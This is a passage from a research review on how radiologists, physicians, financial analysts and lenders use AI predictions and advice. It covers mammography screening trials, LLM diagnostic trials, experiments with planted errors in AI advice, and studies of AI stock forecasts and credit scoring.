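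The best policy therefore sent most cases either to the AI or to an unaided radiologist. In the calculation for cloudy patches on the lung, where a radiologist's reading cost $10, the AI decided nearly all cases if a missed finding cost less than $100. As the cost of a miss rose, radiologists read up to 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. A missed diagnosis will often cost far more than $100, so the policy does not replace radiologists.

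This conclusion depends on how radiologists currently use AI. If they combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would assign many more cases to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The radiologists in the experiment had read instructions and seen 50 examples of the AI's output, but the experiment did not test longer training or feedback. It also considered one finding at a time, while a radiologist looks for many. The five specialists who set the right answers could share a mistake, although the results held under several other ways of setting those answers.

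### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested the opposite danger by giving radiologists advice that was sometimes deliberately wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

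| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. The table doesn't show how the same radiologists would have rated these mammograms without advice, so we can't tell exactly how many errors the suggestions caused.

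The harm from wrong advice also depends on how often the advice is wrong. In the last 40 mammograms, the suggestions were right 70% of the time. If the percentages in the table apply to those 40, inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time overall. Very experienced ones were right about 71% of the time, barely above the 70% they would have scored by copying every suggestion. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced group would be right about 77% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how radiologists respond to a wrong suggestion than of how many errors they would make with a real product.

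Dratsch's radiologists seem to have relied on AI too much and Agarwal's too little, but the findings are compatible. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the average weight radiologists gave AI advice across many cases, while Dratsch and colleagues looked separately at cases where the advice was wrong. Agarwal's radiologists also saw a probability, such as 40%, and had to decide what to do with it, whereas Dratsch's saw a BI-RADS category that they could simply accept. The studies used different images and participants as well, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

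### Later reader studies

More recent experiments also compare reading with AI to reading without it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in brain arteries, on 20 scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms, such as an artery that was harmlessly split in two. Of 30 readings involving these false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 19 as free of aneurysms without the AI but only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

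This result supports Dratsch's finding that experience protects against wrong advice, and here it protected completely. But each group made only 30 readings in each condition, and a false alarm is only one kind of AI error. A system that missed an aneurysm might still have reassured the very experienced readers.

Using AI well also takes more than resisting wrong advice. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of their data by Yu and colleagues (2024), in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists gained from AI. They also cite Martin (2026), who found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately.

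In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they revised their reading of a mammogram after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the rating, some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A radiologist can check a missed spot that the AI points out, but may gain confidence from its output without looking at the image again.

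Researchers have also begun to test advice from large language models. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainees, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This count can include mistakes the trainees would have made without the AI.

### Triage in the Swedish trial

European screening programmes normally use double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites an earlier meta-analysis, which estimated that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is a small gain for twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

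Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a Swedish randomised trial, tested whether AI could direct the second reading to the women most likely to benefit from it. Between April 2021 and December 2022 it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to a procedure with AI, which worked as follows:

1. A commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations received each score.
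2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10 the program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists read the images before turning the marks on.
4. The program flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest risk. The radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
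5. The radiologists cleared or recalled each woman, and could refer a difficult case to a meeting where two of them decided together.

The AI never cleared or recalled anyone by itself. The program failed to process 342 examinations, and these received standard double reading. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read examinations on the single-reading list.

Double reading of 10,000 examinations takes 20,000 readings. Reading every examination once and only the top-scoring tenth a second time takes 11,000, or 45% fewer. The risk from reading the rest only once is small because the cancers are concentrated in that tenth. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the same version of Transpara gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers that screening had found. If 10,000 examinations contained 50 such cancers,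 about 44 would be among the 1,000 read by two radiologists and about 6 among the 9,000 read by one.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the trial's effects on detection and workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported its main result, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. In the table, false alarms are recalls minus cancers found.

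| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and nearly the same number of false alarms. The 44% is a reduction in readings rather than minutes, so the saving in radiologists' time could be larger or smaller.

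The trial set out to show that the interval-cancer rate with the AI procedure was no more than 20% higher than with double reading. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the procedure passed that test. But the reduction could be due to chance, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, also describes it as non-significant.

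The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, or 11 fewer, while screening with AI found 76 more cancers. On these figures, most of the additional cancers would not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some would probably have been found at the next screening, in which case AI led to an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those is overdiagnosis, which leads to needless treatment.

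Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small and not yet in the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and about half of these were of the highest grade. The expert panel took this as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. Lång was more cautious in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, saying that studies of later screening rounds and of costs are still needed to establish the long-term benefits and risks.

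All the radiologists in MASAI worked at one hospital unit, with one make of mammography machine and one AI system. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it showed augmentation but could not test for complementarity.

### The German study

PRAIM, a much larger study in Germany, covers more sites and machines but is weaker evidence of cause and effect. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women whom 119 radiologists screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every examination, and each chose whether to use the AI. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the system.

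Vara's software tagged over half of the examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. The radiologist read these without help and saw an alert only when about to judge the examination normal. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers. Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose alerts were rejected also had cancer.

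After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they did not. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of the extra cancers were in situ, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern in this study than in MASAI.

The adjustment matters because the groups differed. Some radiologists used the AI software for the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this during the study and had to change their analysis. Before adjustment, the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Several checks found no sign of remaining bias, but they can't rule it out without random assignment. The higher detection rate is more convincing because the randomised Swedish trial also found an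 increase.

### Why a workflow can succeed where advice disappoints

The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues had to decide in each case how much the AI's probability should change their minds, and they did it badly. In the Swedish procedure, a case with an AI score of 10 went to a second radiologist whether or not the first one trusted the AI. The weighting errors that Agarwal and colleagues found therefore could not affect who got a second reading, although the radiologists could still misjudge the score when they read the images.

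The timing of the advice may also have helped. In both screening studies, radiologists looked for cancer themselves before the software marked suspicious areas, so the marks prompted them to look again. Dratsch's radiologists, by contrast, had a complete rating in front of them. Screening also includes many images that an AI can rate as normal with high confidence, which were the cases in which AI predictions helped Agarwal's radiologists.

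The AI can contribute without influencing any radiologist's first reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which the radiologists could not see the AI's results. A case went to a joint discussion if the AI's score exceeded a threshold, even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Eisemann and colleagues report that in the same study, one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

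These explanations are plausible, but the trials did not test them separately. MASAI introduced triage, marks and the instruction on high-risk cases together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed. The results also do not show that its radiologists were free of automation bias. Radiologists could see the score from the start, and a low one may have made some of them less careful. The interval-cancer result suggests only that any such harm did not outweigh the benefits by much.

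MASAI also did not use the division of labour that Agarwal and colleagues favour, since a radiologist read every image. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal in Germany, the programme would have had 57% fewer examinations to read. Compared with double reading without AI, its recall rate would have been 15% lower, and it would still have found 16.7% more cancers.

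In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Leaving the examinations tagged as normal unread would have spared the other 1,885 women a false alarm but missed those 20 cancers. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining images as they did before, which a programme could test only by leaving the tagged examinations unread.

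## Physicians making diagnoses and treatment choices with AI advice

Mammography software gives a score and marks areas of an image. A large language model (LLM) can answer almost any question about a patient, so the doctor has to decide what to ask as well as how much of the answer to believe. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, two-thirds of American physicians use LLMs in clinical practice, and one in five consult them for second opinions on patient care. In most experiments on how doctors use LLMs, the doctors work through vignettes, which are written descriptions of a patient, at a computer.

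### The first GPT-4 trial

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to diagnose up to six cases. About half were residents (doctors still in specialist training), and most worked in internal medicine. The cases described real patients but had never been made public, so GPT-4 could not have memorized them. All the physicians could use their normal references, such as Google and UpToDate. A randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available.

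For each patient, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group a physician was in. The researchers also gave GPT-4 alone the same cases and questions, three times each.

| | Median score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with normal references | 74% |
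| Physicians with normal references and GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The adjusted difference between physicians with and without GPT-4 was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this excludes a large benefit but not a modest one, so it does not show that GPT-4 made no difference. GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians without it by an estimated 16 points, but the interval is wide (2 to 30 points) and the estimate is based on only six cases.

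Half of the physicians in this study could use the AI system, but their median score was still 16 points below the system's own. In contests such as the MAI-DxO study, by contrast, doctors compete with a system they cannot use.

### Why access to GPT-4 helped so little

Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have written poor prompts, because an LLM's answers depend heavily on the prompt's wording. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts, while the physicians had no training in prompting, and 14 of the 50 had used an LLM once or never. Physicians who used LLMs more than once a month scored 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, while the others did no better with it. But the confidence interval for that 5-point difference ran from −7 to 16, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

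The physicians may instead have received good advice and discounted it, as Agarwal's radiologists did. A physician who has already settled on a diagnosis might dismiss a suggestion that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial tested neither explanation. However, Goh and colleagues saved nearly all the chats, which could help distinguish between the two. The prompts were probably at fault if the right diagnosis seldom appeared in the chats, whereas a physician who left out a right diagnosis that did appear had discounted it.

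The scoring may also have favoured the model. The final diagnosis was worth at most 2 points, while the findings for and against three diagnoses were worth up to 12. An LLM writes out full lists of findings in seconds, but a physician who spends about nine minutes on a case, as these did, may reach the right diagnosis and leave the lists short. Part of GPT-4's lead could therefore come from more complete lists. This can't be the whole explanation, because the physicians with GPT-4 could have copied its lists. Either they did not ask for them or they saw no point in writing them out.

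*From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial, addressed the prompting explanation by using a custom version of GPT-4. The model had standing instructions for working through a diagnosis with a clinician, so less depended on the clinician's prompts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reviews the trials since Goh's and reports signs that doctors benefit more when they have had training in AI or when the system is part of a collaborative workflow.

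### Treatment decisions and later trials

Goh's group ran a second trial on deciding what to do for a patient, rather than on diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked through five cases, again with or without GPT-4. Treatment questions often have several defensible answers, so experts wrote the scoring rules through a Delphi process, in which a panel revises its judgements over several rounds until it largely agrees.

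*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, reports that in another trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.2. They also took about two minutes longer per case, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time. The review suggests that the task, the information available, the scoring or the way physicians used the model could explain why the two trials' results differ. But the results may not differ much, since a true benefit of 5 points would be compatible with both confidence intervals.

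*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a much larger effect from a trial that ran in Pakistan from December 2024 to May 2025. The 58 physicians who completed it had all taken an AI course that covered the abilities and limits of LLMs. Those with an LLM scored 71.4% on average and those without one scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points. The two groups took about the same time.

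The researchers conclude that doctors need education in AI, but their trial can't show this because both groups received the training and differed only in access to the LLM. Comparing the trained physicians with Goh's untrained ones can't show it either. The unaided physicians in Pakistan scored far lower than Goh's, so an LLM had more to add, and the models and circumstances also differed. The trial found strong augmentation but no complementarity, since the trained physicians with the LLM scored 11.5 points below the LLM alone.

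Medical students may be an exception. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed three cases of joint and immune disease. They were right 77.5% of the time with ChatGPT-4o and 32.4% without it, and with it they also did better than the model alone. The model could have scored quite differently on another three cases, so this is only weak evidence that novices can improve on an LLM.

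Few experiments involve real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which a chatbot called PreA supported some patients' consultations. To check whether doctors were simply adopting PreA's assessments, the researchers tested whether a classifier could detect PreA's involvement from a doctor's notes. The classifier did little better than guessing. The researchers also found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

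This result is weaker evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content than the researchers claim when they call it compelling. If PreA's assessment usually matched what a doctor would have concluded anyway, the notes would look the same whether or not the doctor copied it. The result is reassuring about large, systematic changes, but occasional cases in which a doctor accepted a wrong assessment would be hard to detect this way. It also provides no evidence that PreA improved the doctors' decisions.

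In the *Copilot* study, an AI listened to a simulated appointment and offered suggestions while the doctor was still questioning the patient. This setup is closer to a real consultation than a vignette is. The study reports a sign of over-reliance, which is plausible when advice arrives before the doctor has formed a view.

### Advice with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment, also in Pakistan, in which researchers deliberately added errors to some of the model's answers, unlike in the trials discussed so far. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six vignettes in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate an AI's output critically. Each vignette came with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o that physicians could consult or ignore. One group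 received the recommendations unaltered, while the other received them with errors inserted in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, its reasoning score on the three with wrong advice must have been about 62%, a drop of 23 points. The same calculation gives about 62% for the share of correct diagnoses. So the physicians often resisted the wrong advice, or never looked at it. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

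The researchers describe the drop as automation bias. The drop shows that wrong advice led trained physicians into errors they would otherwise have avoided. It is harder to say whether they gave the advice too much weight, because following a usually reliable system can be sensible when nothing in the case suggests the advice is wrong.

The experiment also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians with the flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. The earlier trial in Pakistan can't provide that comparison. Physicians given ordinary LLM advice scored 71.4% in that trial and 84.9% in this experiment, which suggests that the cases or the participants were too different to compare.

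Deliberately manipulated advice can do more damage. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint, not yet peer reviewed, in which 225 physicians received AI advice on written cases from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. When the advice steered towards a harmful option, physicians made a harmful choice in 49.4% of the decisions it targeted, compared with 2.0% when the advice was not steered. The preprint reports that only two of the 225 physicians detected the manipulation.

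The gap is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it, but it measures the effect of advice designed to lead physicians to a particular harm, not the effect of ordinary mistakes. An LLM's own errors may be less persuasive, or may occur where they matter less. The result is most relevant to hospitals where an outsider, or a supplier with something to sell, could alter the AI system.

### A warning next to the advice

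Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, followed up the planted-error experiment with a possible remedy. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to one of two displays. Everyone could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six vignettes, and three of its recommendations contained serious errors that the researchers had inserted. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw two additions:

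- A general cue stated how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, so that physicians would know what to expect of it overall.
- A rating for each case gave the recommendation's estimated accuracy as a number and as a traffic-light colour. The rating was the average of estimates from three LLMs of different families.

The physicians with the additions scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be substantial or very small. The study is a preprint, and because the two additions appeared together, its results cannot show which one helped. The rating for each case seems more likely to have helped, because a general accuracy figure is the same for good and bad recommendations and so doesn't help physicians tell them apart.

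Using planted errors may also have made the ratings look more helpful than they would be in practice. The researchers inserted the mistakes, so the three rating models were not especially likely to make the same ones. In a hospital, the mistakes would be ChatGPT's own, and models trained on similar texts may well share them. A green light next to a shared mistake could make a doctor more confident in it. Testing the ratings on ChatGPT's own mistakes would show how much of the benefit remains.

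### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors learn what happened to some of their patients, and those outcomes should reveal a faulty AI system. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors notice faults this way. In two online experiments, 223 people who said they worked as doctors treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classed half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, participants saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

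The drug had the same effect on both groups, so the labels were irrelevant. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Effective drug | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
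| "Lowly sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for the "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for the "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

After treating all 60 patients, physicians in the first experiment rated the reliability of the AI's classification at 3.65 out of 5 on average, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". The second experiment did not include this question. Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels more closely, another sign that stated trust predicts reliance poorly.

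Physicians may have made the labels look correct by acting on them. With the effective drug, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" ones. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would then recover, a difference due entirely to how many patients received the drug. To notice this, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered at the same 70% rate. With the useless drug, the average physician left six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show clearly that patients recovered equally well without it.

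The same effect could hide a system's errors in a real clinic. If a program predicts that a treatment won't help certain patients and doctors withhold it, nobody collects the evidence that would show the prediction was wrong.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no medical history to consult and probably assumed that someone had validated the AI. Doctors also learn in training to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons justify the physicians' treatment decisions better than their final ratings of the drug, because by then they had just seen its results in dozens of patients.

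The experiments do not show that AI labels mislead physicians more than other labels would, because no group received labels from another source. Members of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier version that did not describe the classification as AI-based. Physicians may be as vulnerable to a bad label from a colleague or a textbook.

### How often the advice is wrong

A vignette experiment can show what doctors do with a wrong recommendation, but the researchers decide how often they meet one. Half of the recommendations in the planted-error experiments were wrong for some or all participants. The effect of AI advice in practice depends on the true rate, and the dependence is simple to work out. Let *u* be doctors' average score without advice, *r* their score when the advice is right, *w* their score when it is wrong, and *e* the share of cases in which it is wrong. Then

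$$\text{average effect of advice} = (1-e)(r-u) - e(u-w)$$

and the advice helps on average only if

$$e < \frac{r-u}{r-w}$$

The 2025 planted-error experiment suggests that *r* is about 85%, assuming all the unaltered advice was right, and that *w* is about 62%. The experiment had no unaided group, so *u* is unknown. The table shows how much the value of *u* matters.

| Score without advice | Gain when advice is right | Loss when it is wrong | Advice helps if it is wrong in fewer than |
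|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 points | 18 points | 21% of cases |
| 75% | 10 points | 13 points | 43% of cases |
| 70% | 15 points | 8 points | 64% of cases |

The more accurate doctors are without AI, the more accurate its advice has to be to help them. An LLM that helps doctors in a clinic without specialists could make specialists' decisions worse.

An older study did measure how accurate clinicians were without AI. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, with and without help from a model that was not an LLM. According to McKnight's Senior Living, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time unaided. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3. If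 some patients got biased advice and the rest got standard advice, overall accuracy would fall below the unaided level once the biased share passed 2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%. The share of patients who got wrong advice could differ from this figure, because the standard model also made mistakes.

PPC Land reports a Stanford study of LLMs that found severe errors in 22% of cases. This figure and the 20% measure different things, so comparing them can't show that LLM advice does more harm than good. Of the severely harmful mistakes in the Stanford study, 76.6% were omissions, such as failing to recommend a vital test. A doctor who had already thought of the test might order it anyway, but one who hadn't would see nothing in the advice to question. A wrong suggestion can at least be checked against the patient's record.

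The rate also depends on what the clinician tells the model. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions*, found that clinicians' input can push even leading models toward better or worse decisions. A doctor who mentions a mistaken suspicion may therefore get worse advice than the model would have given from the bare facts, and tests of the model alone don't measure this effect.

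Wrong answers also don't occur at random. Researchers who plant errors can put them in cases that doctors would otherwise solve, where bad advice can do the most harm. A model's natural errors may cluster in difficult cases that doctors would often get wrong anyway, which would make the loss smaller than the formula suggests. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* avoids this problem by using GPT-4's own answers to published image cases, which were frequently wrong. The format of the explanation affected physicians' accuracy with the model's help, so *r* and *w* depend partly on presentation. They probably also depend on *e*, because doctors who rarely meet an error may stop checking, which would lower *w* as the model improves.

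Vignettes leave out much of a doctor's work too. Goh and colleagues warn that clinicians had already selected and summarized the facts in theirs, so GPT-4's 92% score doesn't measure how well it would question a confused patient or notice what the notes omit. A rubric score is also only indirect evidence of whether patients would recover. The MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup's *Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes*, a registered randomized trial of ChatGPT-5 advice for conditions such as sepsis and acute respiratory failure, is meant to measure patient outcomes directly.

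## Analysts, lenders and savers using AI forecasts and advice

In finance it is often hard to tell a good decision from a lucky one. A share's price a year from now depends on events nobody can foresee, so a careless forecast can turn out to be more accurate than a careful one. The forecaster also has to wait a year to find out. For savers there may be no single right answer, because two people with the same savings can sensibly take different amounts of risk. Forecasts can also affect the prices they predict, since a share price can rise because many investors follow the same recommendation.

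### An AI analyst

Stock analysts at brokerage firms publish target prices, which are forecasts of what a share will cost in 12 months. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built an AI analyst to compete with them. The *Journal of Financial Economics* published the study in 2024 with revised figures, which are used below except where a result is marked as coming from the earlier draft.

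Each time a human analyst issued a forecast for a share, the AI made its own using only information that was already public: the company's past share prices and earnings, data on its industry and the wider economy, and measures of how positive or negative its official filings sounded. The researchers left out analysts' forecasts so that the AI could not copy them. The researchers trained the AI on data from the previous three years, or longer if the market had fallen in that period, and then used it to predict prices that were not in the training data. The final forecast combined predictions from a neural network designed for data that change over time and from two methods that average many decision trees.

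From 2001 to 2018, the AI was closer to the actual result than the human analyst in 54.5% of forecasts, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024). This figure doesn't show how much closer the AI was. The AI won partly because the researchers kept improving the model until it could beat analysts as a group. In the draft, the few analysts who had done better than most of their peers in each of the previous five years did as well as the AI.

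An analyst could hardly have noticed a lead this small. Even if every forecast were independent, it would take about 470 of them to distinguish 54.5% from a coin toss by the usual statistical standard. The draft's sample contained 948,054 forecasts by 11,341 analysts, or about 84 each. An analyst who received the AI's forecasts would learn little from experience about whether to prefer them. A radiologist who hears about biopsy results within weeks is better able to learn from experience.

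Analysts also have incentives to make optimistic forecasts, because their employers may do business with the companies they cover and they may need access to those companies' managers. In the draft, the median forecast was 8% too high. Cao and colleagues trained a program to predict each analyst's bias and subtract it. The correction raised the share of forecasts that beat the AI from 45.5% to 46.5%, so predictable bias explains only about a fifth of the gap between analysts and the AI. The draft had put the figure at 69%, which suggests that this result depends heavily on how the models are built.

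Analysts kept an advantage with companies that were in financial distress, had many intangible assets, such as research and accumulated know-how, or were small and seldom traded. The AI did better when a company had published a lot of information. Cao and colleagues suggest that analysts have an understanding of institutions and industries that the model lacks, and that the model performs poorly in unfamiliar situations. These findings are correlations, so they can't prove either explanation. But they fit the house-price experiment, in which people improved on a more accurate AI because they had seen a photograph that it lacked.

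### What combining the forecasts added

Cao and colleagues then added the analysts' forecasts to the model's inputs. Alpha Architect, an investment firm that summarizes academic research, reports that this combined model was more accurate than the AI alone in 54.8% of forecasts. The analysts' forecasts therefore contained useful information that the AI lacked.

The combined model also avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI's. An error counted as extreme if it was larger than 90% of analysts' errors on the same company over the previous three years. These percentages probably overstate the improvement, because analysts and the AI seldom made extreme errors on the same forecast. The draft includes the figures needed to check this.

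| Draft results | Share of forecasts with an extreme error |
|---|---|
| Analyst | 10.8% |
| AI alone | 12.4% |
| Analyst and AI both | 2.5% |
| Combined model (calculated from the draft) | about 9.9% |

In the draft, the combined model avoided 76% of the analysts' extreme errors, but the AI alone avoided 77%, because its own extreme errors were mostly on other forecasts. Combining the forecasts reduced the rate of extreme errors from 10.8% to about 9.9%. The published model avoided more of both the analysts' and the AI's extreme errors, so its net improvement may be larger.

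This is complementarity by calculation, because a computer made the final forecast and no analyst saw the AI's prediction. Analysts who saw it might give it too little weight, as the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment did. They might also stay optimistic to please a company's managers, even if they believed the AI.

One part of the study comes closer to showing analysts working with AI. Software can estimate customer numbers from satellite images of shops' car parks, which became available for different companies at different times. Once images of a company were available, the analysts covering it improved relative to the researchers' AI, which did not have the images. The improvement was statistically significant only at brokerages that had hired more AI specialists. This evidence is indirect, because Cao and colleagues did not observe whether individual analysts used the images. The improvement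 may also owe as much to the new information as to AI.

### Lenders who could adjust a credit score

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019; published in the *Journal of Accounting & Economics* in 2020) describes a field experiment in which people made the final decision. The lenders were 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later. They subscribed to Credit2B, whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time. Credit2B gives each customer a score from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit limit to each supplier. The suppliers had over 7,000 customers each on average, so they could not study every one closely.

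At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers received a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit. The instructions were to "incorporate your expertise and private information". The other half saw only the recommendation.

The second group also used its own judgment. Before the experiment, the amount suppliers lent differed from the recommended limit by 62% on average. The slider gave suppliers more discretion because it changed the limit in the Credit2B report, which many needed to get a loan approved. After its introduction, the gap between recommended and actual lending grew 18% more among suppliers with the slider than among the others. The experiment therefore compared more human discretion with less, and it couldn't show whether suppliers and the AI together outperformed the AI alone.

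Suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and a few large increases, without lending more in total, and moved some credit to customers with lower scores. Their customers' payment records and credit scores still improved more than those of the other group's customers. This difference was detectable only among private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. Suppliers deal with their customers regularly and may hear about a delayed project or a large new order, which matters most when little else is known about the firm.

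Discretion had a different effect where suppliers were competing for a customer. Those with the slider took on worse credit risks but received more orders. These decisions were mistakes if the aim was to avoid late payment, as the model was designed to do, but a supplier that also wanted sales may have been right to accept the risk. Costello and colleagues could not observe the suppliers' motives, and they followed the suppliers for only three months after the slider appeared. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

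### Loan officers

Other evidence is less favourable to human judgement. *Rise of the Machines*, a randomized experiment on car loans, found that decisions by an algorithm brought 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than decisions by people. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on complex and risky ones.

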